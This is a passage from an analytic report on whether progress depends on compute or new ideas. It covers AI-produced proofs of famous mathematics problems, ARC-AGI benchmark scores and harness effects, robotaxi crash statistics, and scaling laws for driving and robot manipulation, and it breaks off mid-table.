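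But nobody can choose in advance which problem the money will solve. The 63 failures also don't show that those problems need a new idea. If a model fails 100 independent tries, p could still be as high as 3%. After 1,000 failures, it could be 0.3%. A buyer can't tell from failures alone whether another thousand tries will solve a problem or whether the model never will. A newer model may also change p for every problem on the list.

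### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI started an unreleased model working on all six prize problems that were then unsolved. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Brown as saying that the company didn't expect the model to solve any.

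IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 100 agents first worked for 50 hours on the related Euler equations. OpenAI then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, so their attempts were not independent. They produced a proof that a flow driven by a smooth force can reach infinite speed in finite time. Translating the proof into Lean code took another 17 hours.

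NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the cost at $6–10 million, using OpenAI's prices for its best public model. The search across all the problems cost perhaps $15–20 million. Compute clearly mattered, but OpenAI hasn't reported what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved on the same problem, so we don't know whether 10,000 were necessary.

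The main approach may not have come from compute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, with help from Anthropic and OpenAI models. OpenAI started its search after hearing rumours about their work, and its model used the same broad approach. Buckmaster wrote that "almost nobody" else was pursuing it, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*.

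Buckmaster believes that OpenAI or its agents knew about the approach. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs, though it says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If knowledge of the approach reached the model, the agents may have carried out an idea that people had already found.

By December 2026, mathematicians generally believed that OpenAI had solved the problem, mainly because the Lean code compiled. But a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the code doesn't prove what is written in the accompanying 166-page paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code still contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The formal proof is therefore better supported than the paper.

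On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

### Checking 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI says an average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt used the same amount, the total would be closer to 32 hours per family of results, which is still tiny compared with the Navier–Stokes search.

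OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If that's right, most of the improvement came from a better model rather than from thousands of attempts at each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems it failed to solve, without which nobody can calculate the success rate.

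Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. By the end of November, about 42% of the main results had been formalised in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unformalised ones contain errors, possibly serious.

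Lean code doesn't guarantee that a manuscript's main claim is right either. Buzzard wrote that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a weaker result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything.

In mid-November, Buzzard said that nobody had yet systematically run the tests needed to trust the rest, though he had no reason to expect failures. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs and finding them internally consistent. His check doesn't establish that each formal statement matches its manuscript.

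### Labour or new ideas

The best evidence that some famous problems remained unsolved for lack of labour comes from Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind much of particle physics. Another Millennium Prize Problem is to prove first that the theory is mathematically sound, and then that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the first part. A committee of five physicists convened by the company accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that its Lean code matched the problem.

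The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On that view, the first part of the problem was compute-bound once a model could do the work of the other nine. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

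The Riemann hypothesis looked more like a problem that needed a new idea. It concerns the zeros of a function that determines how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code.

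*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that volunteers compiled the code and checked it with several independent programs within a day. They also confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had already vetted that statement. This is much stronger evidence than exists for most of OpenAI's manuscripts.

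Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then got ahead of him and supplied key steps, some of which he admits he doesn't yet fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari wonders how much of Alpöge's success with AI reflects skill and how much reflects better models and more compute, and supposes it must be some of both. The announcement didn't name the version of Claude, which makes it even harder for outsiders to separate Alpöge's skill from improvements in the models and compute.

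Mathematicians don't yet know whether these proofs contain important new ideas. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, though he thinks it could after serious rewriting. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says the Riemann proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. James Maynard of Oxford thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

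Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge himself expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Until mathematicians separate the essential steps from the rest of the 17 million lines, they can't tell whether Claude found the new mathematics that Tao expected or managed without it.

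## The ARC-AGI puzzles

Members of the public can solve the puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark, unlike the open problems in the last section, which professional mathematicians had failed to solve. Yet from 2019 to 2024 language models could solve hardly any of the puzzles, however much compute developers used for training. Scores then rose quickly, which makes the benchmark useful for studying what had been missing.

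### What a puzzle asks

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, cells come in ten colours, and the solver gets two attempts.

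In the first pair of an invented example, the input grid has three blue shapes on a black background. The largest, which is also the only one with a hole, turns red in the output. In the second pair, a small ring turns red while a large solid block stays blue, so size can't be the rule. In the third, two rings both turn red. The solver concludes that shapes with holes turn red, and colours the new grid accordingly.

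Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The puzzles don't require language or specialist knowledge. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up that foundation, ARC Prize, which now runs the benchmark. It says people can solve 100% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, meaning that at least two people solved each one. The average tester scored only 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize, 2025). A program that reaches 85%, the threshold for the foundation's grand prize, has beaten the average person at a task that takes no training, which is different from matching an expert.

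### Five years of larger models

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* reports that scores improved little while base models, which have had only the initial training on bulk text, grew 50,000-fold in scale. A five-point gain over that growth is about one percentage point for each tenfold increase. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles without a language model, by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

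Chollet argues that a language model stores millions of small procedures learned from text and retrieves the one that fits the prompt. More training adds procedures, but an ARC puzzle requires the solver to combine them into a new one on the spot, which base models couldn't do at any size.

The 5% figure makes the curve look slightly flatter than it was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, scored 14% without help, and GPT-4.5 later scored 10.3%. Scores near zero can also hide progress, as with the ten-step problems in the section on language models. But *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

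Better methods raised scores much faster. During the foundation's 2024 contest, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. The leading teams used test-time training, in which a program adjusts its network on each new puzzle's examples before answering. ARC Prize (2024) was surprised that scores rose only about as fast on a second leaderboard, which allowed large commercial models and a thousand times the compute.

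The top entry on that second leaderboard came from Jeremy Berman, who had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write many small Python programs for each puzzle and evolved the more promising ones. The examples work as a verifier because a program that reproduces all of them is probably right. ARC Prize credits this method with 53.6%, nearly four times what the same model scored alone. Berman used far more inference compute than a single answer needs, but no additional pretraining.

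### o3 at two levels of compute

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, at two levels of inference compute:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| High compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates, and they changed a lot as ARC Prize applied different OpenAI price lists. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded the original figures, which work out to about $17 a puzzle for the low setting on a public set. A later estimate was $200. The compute ratio between the settings is more dependable. The high setting used about 172 times as much compute as the low one and roughly halved the errors, from 24.3% to 12.5%. At the high setting, the model wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, according to a calculation by Toby Ord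 reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

Chollet concluded that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He thought o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle, though he said this was speculation. If he's right, o3 could build a new procedure while answering, which base models couldn't do.

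That supports the view that pretraining alone was the wrong use of compute. It doesn't show that compute was unimportant, since even the low setting used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. Berman's result is the closest thing to a swap test, and it suggests that an ordinary model could solve more than half of the puzzles if someone found a good way to use compute on each answer. ARC-AGI-1 therefore seems to have been insight-bound until researchers found such methods, and then compute-bound for anyone willing to pay thousands of dollars per puzzle.

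OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which complicates the result because ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The o3 that OpenAI later released was a different model, and it scored 53% at its medium setting, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). At its high setting it scored 60.8% for $0.50 a puzzle.

### "Idea-constrained"

Two months before the o3 result, Knoop and Chollet (2024) argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough to win the prize. ARC Prize kept to this position after o3, writing at the launch of ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 that "the current state of AI operates in an idea-constrained environment". TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize's Mike Knoop* (2025) summarises Knoop's view in an interview that June as "AI is idea-constrained, not compute-constrained".

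The evidence at the time supported him. In tests that month, o3-pro cost nine times as much per puzzle as o3 and scored lower. No system reached 10%, and ARC Prize inferred in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* that they all shared the same limitations. ARC Prize had also estimated that the o3 preview might get 15–20% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle.

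The leading score then went from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July 2026. Costs from the first part of that rise help to separate higher spending from greater efficiency:

| System | Reported | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARChitects, a leading 2024 contest entry | March 2025 | 3% | $0.25 |
| o3-pro (high) | June 2025 | 4.9% | $7.55 |
| o3 (high) | June 2025 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
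| Claude Opus 4 | June 2025 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | late 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | late 2025 | 54% | $31 |

Poetiq, an AI company, built a harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions) that makes the model check and revise its answers repeatedly. This added 23 points but cost 38 times as much. Switching from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro added slightly more, 24.5 points, at almost the same price. The contest winners also improved eightfold while spending slightly less per puzzle. So higher spending on each answer can't explain most of the early rise.

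However, cost per puzzle leaves out training, so a lower cost can come from a better idea or from more money spent on training beforehand. NVARC started from the ARChitects' method and relied heavily on artificial puzzles that its team had generated in advance. Commercial developers may have spent far more on training, but they don't publish enough for anyone to check.

Some researchers did show that ideas could replace a lot of compute. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, which learns each puzzle from scratch in about 20 minutes on one gaming graphics card. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Another network, with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where it nearly matched Claude Opus 4.

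Whether Knoop was right depends on what counts as beating the benchmark. By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues were saying that engineering was the main obstacle to high accuracy, but that reaching it efficiently still required new ideas. ARC Prize had always accepted that brute-force search could solve the puzzles given unlimited resources, but it doesn't regard that as intelligence. If the target includes a human-like cost, spending more can't reach it by definition. On accuracy alone, Knoop's claim looks much weaker, because reasoning models went from failing to passing in about a year and nobody has pointed to a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Developers may have had smaller, unpublished ideas, but his claim would be untestable if every change that raises a score counted as a new idea.

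### Practising for the test

Another explanation is that developers trained their models on puzzles like these. The Decoder reported that laboratories were tuning their systems to ARC's logic. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, whether intentionally or not.

ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that gave the grids as numbers, without naming the benchmark or saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the benchmark's colour scheme. This is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training. It doesn't show that the model had seen the test answers, which ARC Prize keeps private.

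Practice could still help a lot. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that few private ones would be unfamiliar. Like AlphaGo Zero's self-play, this method turns compute into training data wherever a program can check the result. If developers did this, compute produced much of the improvement, but the improvement was in skill at ARC puzzles and perhaps little else. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much the practice helped.

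### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with short games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. ARC Prize gave the hidden games different mechanics from the 25 public ones to make practice on the public games less useful.

ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human needs by the number the program needs, then squaring the result. A program that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a program that matched human efficiency on the first level and completed no others would score 6.7%.

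At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new model on the foundation's Standard harness, and 99.9% for the same model on a second harness, the Provider Adapter. The table gives scores on the hidden games, and the cost of each full run, at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
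|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two harnesses differ in what information the model retains between moves. With the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

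With the Provider Adapter, maximum reasoning effort scored only 1.9 points higher than none, a much smaller gain than the Standard results from low effort upwards would reasonably lead one to expect. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning on the adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. The adapter's best run also cost 28% less than the Standard harness's best. An improvement of 37 points therefore came from better memory, with no extra training.

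More reasoning even went with lower total costs, presumably because a model with a good plan needs fewer moves. Because cost in these runs is partly a result of playing well, a plot of scores against spending would be a misleading measure of how much compute improves scores.

### The model and its harness

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for better memory. It said the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

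Putting this beside Astra's results gives a rough swap test:

| | Standard memory | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the memory added 25 points for the older model and 37 for the newer one. Changing the model added 49 points with standard memory and 62 with OpenAI's. The newer model probably contributed more than that, because the hidden games are harder. Both the harness and the model therefore contributed to the result, though many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8% and credited the difference to the model. It isn't known how much of the model's share came from compute, because OpenAI hasn't published what went into training either model.

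ARC Prize originally refused to use special harnesses for its official scores. In one of its tests, a harness that Duke University researchers had developed on a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness was a product of human ingenuity and didn't transfer to the second game. The Provider Adapter is harder to dismiss, because retaining a model's earlier reasoning isn't specific to any one game. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and treats the Standard one as the fair comparison between companies.

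It calls Astra a step change but doesn't claim it has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear endings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the arrival of artificial general intelligence to around this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, not general intelligence.

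Another developer, Strands Agents, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 using its open-source harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. That would be further evidence that harnesses matter, but the figure is the developer's own, and outsiders can normally test only on the public games. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves, which shows that a perfect public score can mean very little.

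At maximum effort on the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had predicted that programs would still need much more trial and error than people even after they could win. Astra was much more expensive than the human testers, though. Its best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 hidden games, while ARC Prize paid the testers about $13 per attempt.

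## Driving and robot manipulation

A driving mistake can kill somebody, whereas a mistake in an ARC-AGI-3 game wastes only a few moves. Driving and handling objects also depend on facts about the physical world, which developers can't generate from a set of rules as they can in Go. By late 2026, driverless cars were crashing less often than human drivers in the parts of US cities where they operated. They still couldn't drive everywhere a person can, and robots were further behind at handling objects.

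### Where driverless cars stand

Alphabet's Waymo had more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities in September 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports over 500,000 paid rides a week. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California that September, but drove nearly half its miles there without a passenger.

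Waymo publishes its own crash rates for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently studied about 50 million of the miles driven between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates from that study, which appear in the last row:

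| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Critics cited by Infobae object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS found Waymo's advantage varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where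 the sample was small.

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data*, from the Arizona news site Tucson.com. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that police or firefighters have occasionally had to rescue stuck vehicles in San Francisco.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in 2025 that the company's robotaxis would reach half the US population by the end of the year. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that at the deadline they were operating only in Austin, with a safety monitor in every car. They had nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles, or about one every 55,000 miles.

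Jacobs compares that figure with police-reported human crashes, which is unfair to Tesla because robotaxi companies must report any physical contact. Waymo reported 797 crashes in six months under the same rule. Waymo says it drives four million miles a week, which works out to about one crash every 130,000 miles, with nobody in the car to intervene. Tesla's nine crashes are too few for a precise comparison, but it was probably behind Waymo.

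In July 2026 Tesla claimed that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, a driver would average one or two police-reportable crashes over that distance, with about a one-in-five chance of none.

Tesla's new Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the four in driverless service happened at about 8 km/h or less, and that the two with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five interventions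 by remote operators in federal crash reports. Those reports don't show how often the cars need remote help on ordinary trips.

### A scaling law for driving

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) measured how much compute helps. Using 447,000 hours of human driving that covered 5.6 million miles, they trained transformers to take in five seconds of traffic and predict the next eleven seconds for eight road users. The models predict each road user's next small movement, much as a language model predicts the next word.

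The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. At the best model size for each compute budget, the prediction error followed this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

C is the training compute, a and b are fitted constants (b is negative), and L∞ is a floor like E in the Chinchilla law. The curve was already bending towards this floor. Baniodeh and colleagues think the main causes are limited data, overlapping training examples and simplified information about each scene, though some unpredictability in people's movements may also contribute.

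With ten times the compute, the best driving model was about 4.3 times larger and needed about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same compute, it was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of driving data to learn unusual manoeuvres.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee better driving. A model predicting recorded traffic always starts from a position that a human driver reached, but when it drives, a small steering error puts it in a slightly different position, and further errors can build on the first. The researchers therefore tested their models in 30-second simulations. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible plans, picked one close to the average with some preference for making progress, and followed it for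 a tenth of a second. A run failed if the model caused a collision or got significantly ahead of or behind where the human driver had been.

Failures fell as training compute grew, following a curve similar to the one for prediction error. Earlier studies had often found that models with lower prediction error didn't drive better, but those studies compared models with different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues kept the design the same. This is good evidence that compute improves planning. It doesn't show how many real crashes a larger model would avoid, because some "failures" were only differences in pace and training compute varied by little more than two orders of magnitude. The researchers say this range is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

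### Why rare events resist scaling

Suppose there are a thousand kinds of unusual situation on the road, and each arises once every ten million miles. A car would meet one every 10,000 miles on average, but a dataset of 5.6 million miles would contain no examples of about 57% of them. Training a larger network on the same drives can't supply the missing examples, although the network may handle some of these situations by generalising from others. These gaps would barely affect the average error, because nearly all the test data is ordinary driving.

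Rare events also make it hard to prove that a car is safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND research institute, calculated how many miles a test would need. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than people, n has to be large enough that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

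n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

An average human driver would be involved in about three deaths over that distance, with about a 5% chance of none. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Waymo's fleet covers it in about sixteen months, and by the end of June 2026 the fleet's total was less than four million miles short of it.

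However, the calculation assumes no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so even reaching those totals wouldn't prove that Waymo is safer than people on the same streets. Waymo's software also changes, so older miles are weaker evidence about the current version.

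Measuring the death rate would take even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. Waymo's present fleet would need over 40 years to drive that far. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when deaths are few. The 275 million mile figure doesn't have this problem, because it is calculated directly from the probability of seeing no deaths.

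Less severe crashes provide evidence much sooner than fatal ones. At human drivers' rates, Waymo's cars would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but they had about three. It would be surprising if a car that avoided so many serious injuries were worse than human drivers at avoiding deaths, but this could happen if its failures were rare and catastrophic.

### What simulation can replace

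Once developers know of a rare, dangerous situation, they can simulate it thousands of times instead of waiting for it to happen again. They can change the speed or the weather and test new software without endangering anyone.

Only real driving can show which situations occur and how often. Unlike a Go program's practice games, a driving simulator is only a model of the real thing, and it can be wrong. Baniodeh and colleagues used a simulator that combined recordings of real road users with simulated ones trained to imitate people. A recorded pedestrian can't react when the car does something new, and a simulated one may react as no real person would. More compute produces more simulated miles, but it doesn't correct these errors. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction sites came to light after it had started carrying passengers on freeways, which suggests that its earlier testing had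 missed something.

### Robots that handle objects

Evidence on robot manipulation comes mostly from narrower tests. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes experiments on two main tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse. People demonstrated each task with hand-held grippers, and the researchers trained a separate network for each task to imitate the demonstrations.

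Success in new places and with new objects rose roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data. Adding new places and objects helped far more than adding demonstrations with the same ones. After training on only 1,600 demonstrations per task, 50 in each of 32 environments with a different object in each, a network succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. The researchers concluded that generalising was easier than they had expected.

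Robot manipulation is still a long way from general human-level performance. A robot that spills the water one time in ten is not much use in a kitchen. If doubling the number of environments halves the failures, cutting them from 10% to 0.1% would take about 3,200 environments. If halving the failures takes four times as many environments, the same cut would take about 320,000. Each network can also do only one task, while a person can do thousands and learn a new one after watching it once or twice.

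Robots also have far less data to learn from than language models. The 1.4 trillion tokens that DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on would take a person about 70 million hours to read, more than 150 times the length of Waymo's driving dataset. If each of the 1,600 robot demonstrations lasted half a minute, they would total 13 hours. Hours of reading and hours of movement aren't equivalent, but the gap is very large. People usually have to record robot demonstrations on purpose. Ordinary videos show what hands do but don't record the commands that would make a robot do the same.

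### Missing data, missing methods or too little onboard compute

These figures suggest that general manipulation is largely data-bound, and that driving in unfamiliar conditions is partly so. Waymo's researchers drew a similar conclusion from the size of their best models, and suggested collecting more data or choosing it better. They also cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which training on more examples of rare situations significantly improved driving models.

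People need very little practice, which is the strongest reason to suspect that a method is missing. A learner may drive acceptably after 50 hours, while Waymo's dataset contains about 9,000 times as much driving. But a 17-year-old has also spent some 90,000 waking hours watching things move and learning what other people are likely to do. If a method could learn as much from ordinary video, the shortage of demonstrations would matter far less.

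Waymo has tested a limited version of this idea. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested how well the models predicted the Waymo car's own movements. Ten miles of these observations helped as much as two to three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. Waymo's own sensors recorded all the observations, so video from other sources may help less.

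Too little onboard compute is the weakest explanation for the limits of automated driving. A car has to decide within a fraction of a second, whereas a model working on mathematics can run for hours. But the best planning models were small, so developers can train them with more compute and still run them in a car. Generating more possible futures with a small model also improved its predictions, until switching to a larger model became a better use of the compute. These experiments didn't include recognising objects from raw camera images, which may need much larger networks. Onboard compute could therefore matter more for a robot that has to interpret a cluttered kitchen.

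People who expect scaling to work here too can argue that data is scarce but won't stay scarce. Waymo's fleet now drives 5.6 million miles, the size of the whole dataset, in about ten days. A service good enough to attract customers pays for its own data collection, and robots could do the same once they are useful enough to sell. The smooth curves in both fields support this view, since neither study found that performance had stopped improving.

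The argument is stronger for driving, where the cars already earn money and record rare events. Robots first have to become reliable enough for people to pay for them, and until then somebody has to pay for the demonstrations. Even for driving, more autonomous miles don't supply more examples of good human driving, which Waymo's models learned from. Those miles help most if developers can pick out the few moments that contain something new.

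## AI research itself

Developers can't use more compute to learn what happens on roads where no car has collected data, but they might use it to find missing ideas. Go and protein structure prediction both needed a new method before machines could do them well. If AI systems could invent such methods, anyone with enough compute could use them to get the insight, and an insight-bound field would indirectly become compute-bound. AI research is the obvious place to check this, because developers already use their models for it, and each improvement could make the next model a better researcher.

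### What past innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations in the initial training of language models. All of them went into Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models behind those two. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments of the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. Some examples:

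| Innovation | Purpose | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
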